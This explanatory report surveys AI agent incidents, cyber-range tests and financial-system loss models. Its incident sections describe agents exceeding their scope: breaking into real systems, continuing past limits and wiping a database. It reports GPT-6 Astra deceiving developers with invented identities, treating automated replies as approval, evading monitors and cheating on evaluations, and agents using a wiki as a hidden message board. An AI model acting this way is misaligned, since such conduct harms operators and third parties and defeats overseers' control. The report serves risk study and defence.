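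Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. It has since added a monitor that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person.

Google and Meta had similar incidents in tests run by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' cyber skills. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three real targets and stopped each time it recognised that the target was real. This happened in May, and Irregular disclosed it in August. Meta's Muse Spark reached a real system in July through a misconfigured test, which also became public in August. The published account does not establish whether Muse Spark stopped.

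An OpenAI model also got into a real website during an Irregular test, then found and used credentials to operate it. OpenAI reports that Irregular found no known impact beyond the site's own data, though the audit was still under way. Irregular told OpenAI that incidents at other AI companies had come from the same testing environment. Irregular also built the test in which Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, which means it built the tests behind all four of Anthropic's incidents. Much of the evidence from four leading developers therefore comes from one testing company's mistakes, so it is weaker evidence of a widespread problem than the number of developers might suggest. The models still behaved differently from one another once they got out of the test environment.

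The UK AI Security Institute's incident is different because the institute gave the agents internet access on purpose. In July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. These included Mythos 5's attempt, described earlier, to use fake identities to get malicious software accepted. The person it approached refused. According to OpenAI, the incident was detected on July 28 and contained about an hour later. Investigators found no resulting harm.

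The 8% is how often agents exceeded their limits under the test's conditions, and Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns that it is not a failure rate for commercial agents. The Institute had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, and a faulty task prompt led an agent to believe that the task had no solution.

The Institute contained its agents in about an hour, which may matter more than the 8%. By comparison, OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the Medicare break-in, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. An hour would still be a long time in a payment system that sends money within seconds, but a bank might limit the damage before the end of the day.

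### Agents directed by spies and criminals

The best-known case of misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and named GTG-1002. In findings published that November, Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them.

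Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the work, leaving people to make a few important decisions. The agent also exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, which slowed the attackers down. Anthropic did not name the victims, so its account does not show whether the group broke into a bank.

An earlier criminal case did more visible damage. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one person had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and had threatened to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. According to NBC News, the victims included a financial institution and a defence contractor, and the stolen files contained defence information subject to US export controls. The case is evidence that a criminal using an agent has obtained sensitive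 defence data held by a contractor, but not that one has gained access to command systems or weapons.

On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers were using ARTEX, an open-source system for running AI agents, to automate intrusions. The campaigns had begun by August and targeted financial services, government and defence, among other sectors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). The warning, as quoted, did not include how many attempts succeeded or what losses they caused.

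Misuse is harder to study than actions that agents take without direction. When an agent escapes from a company's test, the company has a transcript of every step. When a criminal uses a commercial model, the model's developer may see the requests but not what happened to the victim. If the criminal runs an open-source agent with a model on private computers, AI companies may have no transcript to search, and the victim may be unable to tell the intrusion from ordinary hacking.

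### Whether agents stop when they reach a limit

Bouke collected 22 incidents and checked whether the agent stopped or continued once its task led outside its limits. Each incident had to be public, date from January 2025 to September 26, 2026, and involve a language-model agent using tools to cause, or try to cause, an effect outside the scope its operator had approved. Each also needed a first-hand account from a developer, evaluator, government body or regulator. Bouke accepted press coverage only for dates and context.

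| What the agent did | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Continued | 13 |
| Stopped in every intrusion on recognising that the target was real (Gemini) | 1 |
| Stopped after it had already broken in (Anthropic's research model) | 1 |
| Tried to stop but could not (early Claude Opus 4.6) | 1 |
| Contacted regulators and journalists without permission, in a designed experiment | 1 |
| Not stated | 5 |

The 13 cases show that agents have often continued after reaching a limit, but 13 out of 22 is not the rate at which they do so. The sample overrepresents agents that continued, because an agent that stops usually causes no incident and goes unreported. What counts as one incident also varies. The Hugging Face attack, with about 700 agents, is counted once, and so is a group of separate cases that METR described in a single document.

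Bouke's rule also excludes most misuse, because an operator who orders an attack has approved it. GTG-1002 is therefore not in the sample. Only one of the 22 incidents, in which a coding agent wiped a company's database, happened in everyday use. The others happened in evaluations, training or internal tests, where developers often switch off safeguards. No entry lists a bank, a payment network or an armed force as the target.

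The coding is less certain than the totals suggest. Bouke did the first reading alone. A second reader, who had not seen Bouke's answers, agreed with them in 77% of cases on whether the agent stopped, but in only 55% on whether it could have completed its task within the rules. Most disagreements on the second question arose because one reader thought an account gave enough information to judge and the other did not.

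Impossible tasks seem to matter a great deal. Bouke found that six of the 22 incidents involved a task the agent could not complete within its limits, but nine accounts left this unclear. From OpenAI's figures on the Hugging Face attack, Bouke also calculated that tasks no model had solved were 47 times as likely as solved tasks to come up on the agents' message board. This supports Cotra's view that impossible tasks contributed to the attack, though it doesn't show that they caused it. A company could reduce the danger by giving agents an approved way to report that a task cannot be done, and by making sure it works. In an experiment that Bouke cites, letting OpenAI's GPT-5 refer a task to a person reduced cheating from 54% to 9%.

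Weak boundaries were even more common than impossible tasks. In 19 of the 22 incidents, the agent had an open route to the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. This is somewhat reassuring for a bank that strictly separates its systems, although the developers had also intended to isolate their test environments, and several discovered the opening only after an agent had used it.

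### The outages of November 2026

Between November 12 and 17, 2026, a series of failures hit large American organisations. The official explanations were more ordinary than the hackers or AI agents that many people suspected.

| Organisation | Effect | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, November 12 | Email and other workplace services failed around the world for about a day | A software defect, redirected traffic and reduced server capacity |
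| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), November 13 | Departures stopped nationwide | Network overload linked to a new router |
| JPMorgan Chase, November 16 | Transactions were late | A software bug |
| National Security Agency, November 17 | An internal classified network failed | A fault during scheduled maintenance |

UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) describes social media rumours that hackers would empty bank accounts and shut down the internet that day. When systems began to fail, users connected the failures to the rumours. Some people in the US and UK bought generators and emergency supplies, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting.

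Some experts, including T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, were also suspicious. Marlin told the Los Angeles Times that so many failures in such a short time were unlikely to be pure coincidence and suggested a shared supplier, update or dependency, such as AI. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because large organisations have outages all the time and the first failures made people look for more. To judge whether the week was unusual, one would need to know how many comparable outages happen in an ordinary week. Even if it was unusual, the outages could have had an innocent shared cause.

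Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue University, made the better objection that companies were ruling out a cyberattack while admitting they did not know what had gone wrong. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin claimed "98% certainty" that there had been no attack, according to Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026), but such a figure is worth little without the evidence behind it.

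Microsoft's explanation is the most convincing because it describes a mechanism. A defect introduced in July went unnoticed until extra traffic reached servers that were already short of capacity. As some servers failed, the remaining ones became overloaded. At the worst point, more than 80% of Microsoft's gateway servers had stopped responding, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). These findings were preliminary, but engineers can check them against the server records.

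Investigators of the FAA outage found that old equipment had become unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and the agency's head said there was "zero evidence" of an AI cause. But officials had offered several different explanations, and four days after the outage the transportation secretary said the root cause was still unclear. JPMorgan Chase attributed its delays to a software bug. PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* states that the Microsoft, FAA and JPMorgan Chase failures were unrelated.

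AI may still have contributed indirectly to some of the failures. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI tools find software flaws so quickly that organisations must fix many systems at once, which strains those systems. This is plausible in general, but it fits the best-explained outage poorly, because Microsoft traced that outage to a defect from July and a surge in traffic. Even if a rushed repair did cause a failure, describing the failure as "caused by AI" would confuse it with an attack by an AI agent.

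Reports disagreed on how many flights were cancelled. The FAA counted about 12,462 on November 13. The Guardian reported more than 18,000, and Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* gave more than 2,000. The counts may cover different periods or causes. An incident database that relies on news stories could record any of these figures, and perhaps also the suspicion that AI was involved.

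In the Medicare case in June, an agent broke into a government server and nobody in the government noticed. Many people suspected that AI agents had caused the disruption in November, although the available evidence pointed to faulty software and equipment. Visible disruption is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent was responsible. Investigators need the affected system's records and, where an agent may be involved, its activity logs from the company that ran it.

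### Why cases give neither a rate nor an upper limit

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a type of incident can happen. An AI agent has entered a government server without being instructed to, and another has deleted a real company's records. Estimating how often such incidents happen requires knowing how many times they could have happened, and published accounts almost never include that number.

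They also miss cases that companies do not disclose. Outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had used a public German wiki as a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI viewed the site. The researchers took this as evidence that staff had found out and shut the agents down, but OpenAI had apparently decided not to disclose the episode.

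Bouke's model shows which numbers are missing. The chance that an attempt produces an effect outside an agent's limits is

e = a × b

where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and *b* is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. Suppose each run gives an agent one such opportunity, *a* is 2% and *b* is 50%. The result is 1% per run. At a well-defended bank where *b* is only 0.5%, it falls to 0.01%, or one run in 10,000. If the bank carries out 10,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one success is still about 63%.

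These percentages are invented because the real ones are unknown. Developers usually describe the attempt that succeeded, but not how many others the environment blocked. A long list of incidents could therefore come from agents that often try to exceed their limits or from environments that rarely stop them. The difference matters to a bank because it can change its own defences much more easily than a model's behaviour.

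The worst case so far does not set an upper limit on damage. Most of these agents were looking for the answer to a question or a test, and most of the systems they reached were small or held little of value. The November outages had no known attacker but did far more damage than the Medicare break-in, and the transportation secretary put the cost of the FAA's failure alone in the billions of dollars. The outages show how much can depend on one network, but not whether an agent could get into such a network and cause the same failure.

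## What controlled tests show about reaching protected networks

Researchers who build a mock network can count an agent's failed break-ins as well as its successes. The most detailed public results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose mock networks represent companies rather than banks or armed forces. In July 2026, AISI's test agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

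### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network, with its own computers, accounts and weaknesses, where people or AI agents can practise attacks. AISI gives an agent a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and lets it work alone over many steps. Earlier tests relied on capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained puzzles about exploiting a particular weakness. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes these puzzles as too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, with little of the monitoring a real attacker would face. A range also tests whether an agent can use what it learned on one computer to get into the next.

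The simplest score is the share of attempts in which the agent reaches the final objective. If the test's designers planned a route through the network, they can also count the steps the agent completed. Partial progress matters for severity because an agent that fails two-thirds of the way through may already control several computers.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network with four sections and about 20 computers, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

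Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave higher success rates, 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol later did better than all of these models.

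Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. If a model finishes 3 out of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. For 6 out of 10, it is about 26% to 88%. Much of the apparent improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be luck, although the newer version also completed a test range that the older one had failed to complete.

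That range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the attempt did not test its skill with industrial controls. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. This is the best evidence from AISI's ranges that an agent can get from a company's computers to its machinery. It matters for armed forces because bases depend on power and water, but it is not evidence that an agent could reach weapon controls.

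Both ranges were easy targets because the agents started with network access and faced no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside.

### A harder range

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy with SpecterOps, a US security company. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has separately administered corporate, management and research systems. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the computers automatically blocks suspicious activity. AISI told the agents only that they had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

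Nobody had planted a route to that objective. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
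| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

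Unlike the results on The Last Ones, these are too consistent to be explained by luck. Twelve successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least about 74% under the same conditions. The agents also formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, none of which AISI had seen on its earlier ranges.

The main problem with the test is that AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the agents reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, although they still had no login details. The test therefore shows what the models could do after getting past the outer defences, but much less about whether they could get past them. Specialists designed the network and government experts reviewed it, yet both missed a serious error. Real networks may contain similar errors, since a bank's network is far larger and changes every week.

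Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other conditions that helped the agents. The software lacked recent security updates, and no security team was watching. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some UK company networks without human help. He also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

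Tests on real products support Haigh's caution. Irregular, the company behind several of the misconfigured tests described earlier, runs a benchmark called FrontierCyber on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra beat Sol at the three lower difficulty levels and found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the highest level.

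### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

AISI told the agents to break in, so the range results measure capability, which is what an agent can do when it tries. They don't measure propensity, which is how often an agent does something harmful in a given situation without being asked. Misuse depends mainly on capability, but a bank that runs its own agent has to worry about both.

In September 2026, AISI published a propensity test of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, run in a simulation with the model's cyber filters switched off. Astra's task was a security test with a limited scope. In 29.2% of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install) on a simulated target outside that scope. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being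 told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

AISI then reworded the task to limit it to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Clearer instructions are useful, but a bank could not rely on them alone.

The two older models never asked for permission before attacking, but Astra often did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Many companies plan to have agents ask before doing anything risky, and this result suggests that this safeguard can fail if nobody reads the requests.

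The 29.2% counts only completed attacks, so it reflects both propensity and ability. In the terms of Bouke's formula, it is the chance that the agent tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. As an invented example, suppose both models attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%. The results would be about 29% and 6%, even though the models were equally inclined to attack. AISI did find that Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often, so its propensity was probably higher too, but the gap between 29.2% and 6.3% may overstate the difference in propensity.

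OpenAI's own tests rank the models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

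Both sets of results could be right, because how often a model exceeds its limits depends on the situation. Astra may stay within its limits more often than Sol on most tasks but less often on the kind that AISI chose. OpenAI acknowledges that finding no failures in its tests does not establish reliability in other settings. A bank would therefore learn little from a single rate unless the test resembled the bank's own work.

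Agents may also notice that they are in a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its September results. An agent that notices might attack more freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or behave better because it suspects that someone is checking. AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

A model's ability to hide from monitors may also never show up in ordinary use. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that it found this mainly by telling the model to do it. This is somewhat reassuring about the model's propensity to evade monitors without being told to, but not about what could happen if a criminal gave it the same instruction.

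### Tests with money, and the missing bank

None of these tests resembles a real core banking system or a classified military network. Zero Energy is most like the office network of a careful company. It has no ledger, payment limits or settlement system, and AISI's blog describes no range based on a bank or an armed force. Banks and defence ministries may have tested agents privately without publishing the results.

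OpenAI has run a more limited test that does involve money. It placed Astra in realistic browsing and workplace settings and looked for destructive actions, including unauthorised transactions. Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take them. The test measures whether an agent misuses tools it already has, which is a more immediate concern for many banks than whether it can break into a network. Astra could still make too many unauthorised payments for a bank to accept, even if it makes fewer than Sol.

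Some government tests concern financial crime. In 2025, an international exercise that included AISI tested agents for risks such as fraud and leaks of sensitive information. AISI has also developed a way to measure how much text-based models can help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. Helping a fraudster write convincing messages is very different from entering a payment system, so this work doesn't show whether an agent could enter one.

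A range for a bank would need to be scored differently, by how much money left the bank and could not be recovered, and by how long staff took to stop the payments. Suppose an agent took administrative control of a mock bank's office network but could not move any money, because a second person had to approve each large payment on a separate system. That would be a complete success on a range like Zero Energy but a failure for a thief. Another agent might send $3 million to the wrong accounts without breaking into anything, using a credential the bank had given it, as in the overnight-invoice example.

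On a military cyber range, whether an agent gains control of the network would be a poor measure of the harm it could cause. An agent that changed a few delivery records without taking control of any system might delay fuel for a whole unit. A useful test would include the officers who rely on those records and measure how soon they noticed the error.

### From a range to a real network

Some test conditions overstate the danger agents pose to a real bank or armed force, and others understate it.

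| Condition in the tests | Likely effect on the estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No active defenders and no penalty for alerts | Too high | A security team might stop the agent partway |
| A network path from the start to the target | Too high for isolated networks | An air gap removes that path |
| A start inside the network | Too high | A real attacker must first get in |
| Some protections off, older updates | Too high | A well-run bank would have both in place |
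| Safeguards off | Too high for commercial agents | Developers' filters block many attacks |
| A limited token budget | Too low | Agents were still making progress when it ran out |
| No human guidance | Too low | An expert could help an agent that got stuck |
| Runs of hours or days | Unclear | More time helps the agent, but also the defenders |
| A small, tidy network | Unclear | Real networks are harder to search but contain neglected systems |

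Cheating could also inflate the scores. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that reaches the objective by exploiting a fault in the test shows skill, but perhaps not the skill the researchers meant to measure.

The lack of defenders is probably the biggest reason to think the results are too high. If a security team had a 10% chance of noticing and stopping an intruder in each hour, an agent that needed 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would finish undetected about 1% of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, the chance would be about 20%, and at the pace of its fastest run, about 57%. The 10% is invented, and AISI did not measure how well the models could avoid detection. But the calculation shows that a faster agent, besides being cheaper to run, gives defenders less time to stop it.

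When agents attacked Hugging Face, the company took about two days to lock them out, much longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. Large banks would probably respond sooner because their staff watch their networks at all hours, but no public test has measured how much sooner.

Air gaps, which physically separate a network from any outside connection, limit what the ranges can show about armed forces. In every range described here, the agent could send traffic towards its target, so even a perfect score is weak evidence about a network without such a path. But air gaps can fail. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a removable drive. An agent that cannot cross an air gap might try to persuade a person to do it, so Astra's use of fake identities is relevant to isolated networks.

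Token limits lead these tests to underestimate what an attacker could achieve. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A well-funded attacker could pay for more. If an agent succeeded against a real target only once in 100 attempts, and each attempt cost $168, a success would cost $16,800 on average. The 99 failures would be a bigger problem for the attacker than the money, because any of them might alert the defenders.

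The missing safeguards probably make the results much too high for a bank that buys a commercial agent with its filters on. The results are more realistic for a criminal who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, because the criminal can remove its safeguards. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

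Test results also go out of date quickly. AISI measures cyber tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new one. They did so well on the longest tasks that the test could no longer measure their limits. The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

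AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and to start some agents outside the network and others inside. That should help separate the difficulty of getting in from the difficulty of moving around inside. It will not show whether an agent that controls a bank's office computers could change an account balance.

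## How an agent could damage the financial system, and how large the loss could be

If an AI agent takes control of a bank's office computers, the only immediate cost is that of removing the agent. It could then use that access to cause further financial losses in a handful of ways. People and faulty software have caused most of these kinds of loss before, so banks and regulators already have defences against them.

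| Channel | How access becomes loss | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Money goes to accounts that thieves control | Payment caps, second approvals, recall of reversible payments |
| Payment outage | Customers and other banks go unpaid | Standby systems, central bank lending to banks short of cash |
| Corrupted records | Nobody can trust the balances | Backups, comparison with other banks' records |
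| Trading errors | A firm makes bad trades faster than staff can react | Order limits, trading halts, an off switch |
| Failure of a shared supplier | Many firms stop at once | Staged updates, a second supplier |
| Mass withdrawal of deposits | A bank runs out of cash | Deposit insurance, transfer caps, central bank lending |

The headline figure for a financial incident is often the amount of money that moved or failed to move, which can be far more than the amount lost.

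### Theft and trading errors

In February 2016, thieves broke into the systems of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. In its name, they sent 35 payment instructions worth about $951 million to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held its dollars. Five payments, worth $101 million, went through. A bank handling one of them, a $20 million payment to Sri Lanka, noticed a misspelt name and stopped it. The other $81 million reached the Philippines, where most of it was laundered through casinos.

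The New York Fed held back the other 30 instructions, partly because a word in a branch's address matched the name of a company under sanctions. That coincidence and a spelling mistake helped limit the thieves to less than 9% of what they had asked for, so an assessor using the airline method described earlier would hesitate to call those barriers effective.

An agent would probably spell the names correctly, and it could split a theft into small payments. Under a cap of $10,000 per payment, moving $951 million takes 95,100 payments, which a program could send far more easily than a person. A cap on the total that one credential can send in a night is much harder to get around. Thieves also need accounts to receive the money, and banks check identities before opening them, so a shortage of usable accounts may limit a theft more than the agent's speed does.

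The chance of recovering money depends on how it was sent. A customer can dispute a card payment weeks later. But payments over Fedwire, the system US banks use to send each other large sums, are final once they settle, as Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) point out in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*.

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more to a software error than Bangladesh Bank lost to theft. Knight's staff had installed new software on only seven of eight servers, and on August 1, 2012, old code on the eighth began sending unintended orders. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Knight's systems had sent automated emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

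If Knight's losses built up evenly, switching its system off after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. Trading halts are less reliable, because exchanges impose them when prices move sharply, and a firm can lose a great deal on shares whose prices barely change. Knight needed $400 million from outside investors to survive. But other traders gained much of what Knight lost, so the economy lost far less than the firm did.

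Knight's software repeated one mistake, and an agent with permission to trade could do the same. An automatic limit on the agent's total position would stop it. Unlike Knight's software, the agent might look for another account to trade from, since agents in tests have often looked for ways around a restriction. The limit therefore has to be in a system the agent cannot change.

### Shared suppliers and records nobody can trust

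On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly, including about $1.15 billion lost by banks.

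CrowdStrike's customers had given it permission to change software on their computers, so the update had no defences to get past. An agent that maintained such software would have the same access to customers' computers, and so would a criminal who took over the supplier's systems. A standby system is little help if it runs the same software and installs the same update. Suppliers can limit the damage by sending each update to a few customers first and waiting before sending it to the rest, but this works only for faults that appear quickly.

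Crashed computers are easy to notice, but a bank may operate for weeks without knowing that its records are false. Eisenbach and colleagues expect false records to lengthen recovery considerably, because the bank has to establish who owes what and may face legal disputes about it. They also cite IBM research in which financial firms took more than six months, on average, to identify a breach.

Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, and an agent falsifies one record in every thousand for 30 days. The bank then has 30,000 false records but does not know which ones they are, so it has to check all 30 million. If staff had noticed on the first day, they could have restored the previous night's copy and checked only that day's payments. After a month, most of the nightly copies also contain false records.

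Other banks' records would help if an agent corrupted one bank's ledger, because a payment between two banks leaves an entry at both, and an agent inside one bank cannot alter the other's ledger. Payments between two customers of the same bank lack this protection. There is no well-documented public case of an intruder corrupting a large bank's ledger, so the possible cost of ledger corruption is more uncertain than that of theft or outages.

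### The New York Fed's model of a bank that cannot pay

Eisenbach and colleagues, economists at the New York Fed, estimated how far the damage would spread if a cyberattack stopped a large US bank from sending payments. They used records of Fedwire payments for 2018, which averaged about $2.8 trillion a day, and reran each day without one bank's payments. The calculation has six steps.

1. Choose one of the five banks that send the most. Together, these five account for close to half of all payments by value.
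2. Assume that it cannot send any payments for a full day but still receives them. Fedwire credits a payment when the sender requests it, even if the recipient's own computers are down.
3. Assume that every other bank pays exactly as it did on the real day.
4. Work out each bank's reserves, the money it holds at the central bank, at the end of the day.
5. Count a bank as impaired if its reserves fall below r − 2σ, where r is its average over the previous 30 days and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much its reserves normally vary.
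6. Add up the assets of the impaired banks.

The attacked bank keeps receiving payments but sends none, so the banks waiting for its payments run short of money. On average, only 6% of institutions become impaired, but they hold 38% of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank's. That share ranges from 22% to 55%, depending on which bank the attack stops. The 38% average and the range come from an earlier version of the study. The version that Eisenbach and colleagues (2022) published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* gives an average of 31%.

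A bank counts as impaired when its reserves fall more than two standard deviations below their average. For example, a bank with average reserves of $10 billion and a standard deviation of $1 billion is impaired when its reserves fall below $8 billion, though it may still be able to pay everyone with what remains. Eisenbach and colleagues had to choose a threshold because they could not observe how low each bank is willing to let its reserves go. In normal times banks stay within about half a standard deviation of their average, so a fall of two would probably alarm their managers. But an impaired bank has not failed, so 38% is best read as the share of banking under unusual strain.

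Alarmed bank managers may stop making payments to keep cash. In a second version of the model, a bank stops sending payments once the gap between its outgoing and incoming payments exceeds its largest gap at any point in 2018. Its recipients then run short of cash and may stop paying too. This hoarding adds only about 1% to the measured impact, but the hoarding banks together withhold payments worth 75% of daily US GDP on average, and the total can exceed 2.5 times daily GDP.

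Those multiples are less alarming than they sound. Banks send each other the same money many times, so Fedwire handled a sum equal to a year's US GDP in a little over seven working days. Most of the missing payments are transfers between financial institutions, and a payment that arrives a day late usually causes no loss. A firm that cannot pay its staff on time may suffer real harm, but the model does not estimate the cost of that harm.

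If the attack continues, the average shortage of cash across the system grows from $122 billion on the first day to about $1 trillion by the fifth. The first day's shortage is smaller than the record $153 billion that US banks had borrowed from the Fed's emergency lending facility a few days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, but covering the fifth day's would require far more lending. If the attack permanently damaged the bank's records and the missing payments became losses, the hardest-hit banks could lose 37% of their core capital, the money that protects a bank from insolvency.

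Central bank lending can help the banks that are waiting for money, but it does little for the attacked bank, which cannot send payments however much cash it has. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest other measures, such as closing banks temporarily while engineers restore systems, suspending minimum reserve rules and building public backup facilities in advance.

They also found weak points outside the five largest senders. An attack on one supplier of data services to large and medium-sized banks would impair 60% of banks by assets. On 23 of the 250 payment days in 2018, simultaneous attacks on a well-chosen group of banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, could have impaired one of the five largest senders. The group needed 24 banks on average. When they included US branches of foreign banks, which can be small but send very large payments, such a group existed on 180 days.

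None of these figures comes with a probability. The model starts with a successful attack, so it measures how damage spreads, not how likely the damage is to start.

### The Lloyd's scenario

Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to estimate the dollar loss from a hypothetical cyberattack on a major payments system that disrupts business around the world. They defined three versions of the attack, estimated the global economic output lost over five years in each, and gave each a probability.

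| Version | Five-year loss | Probability | Stated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | Once in 30 years |
| Severe | About $9 trillion (calculated from the other figures) | 0.50% | Once in 200 years |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | Once in 1,000 years |

The widely quoted figure of $3.5 trillion is the average of the three losses, weighted by probability. It is the expected loss if an attack of this kind happens, not a forecast or the worst case. Lloyd's also reports an expected loss of $140 billion, which allows for the chance that no such attack happens. This matches the three probabilities, which add up to 3.94%, because 3.94% of $3.5 trillion is $138 billion.

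The United States would lose $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion. The total would be level 5, catastrophic, on the MIT harm scale, but less than 1% of what the world produces in five years. "Catastrophic" here means a very large loss spread across many countries, not the collapse of the world economy.

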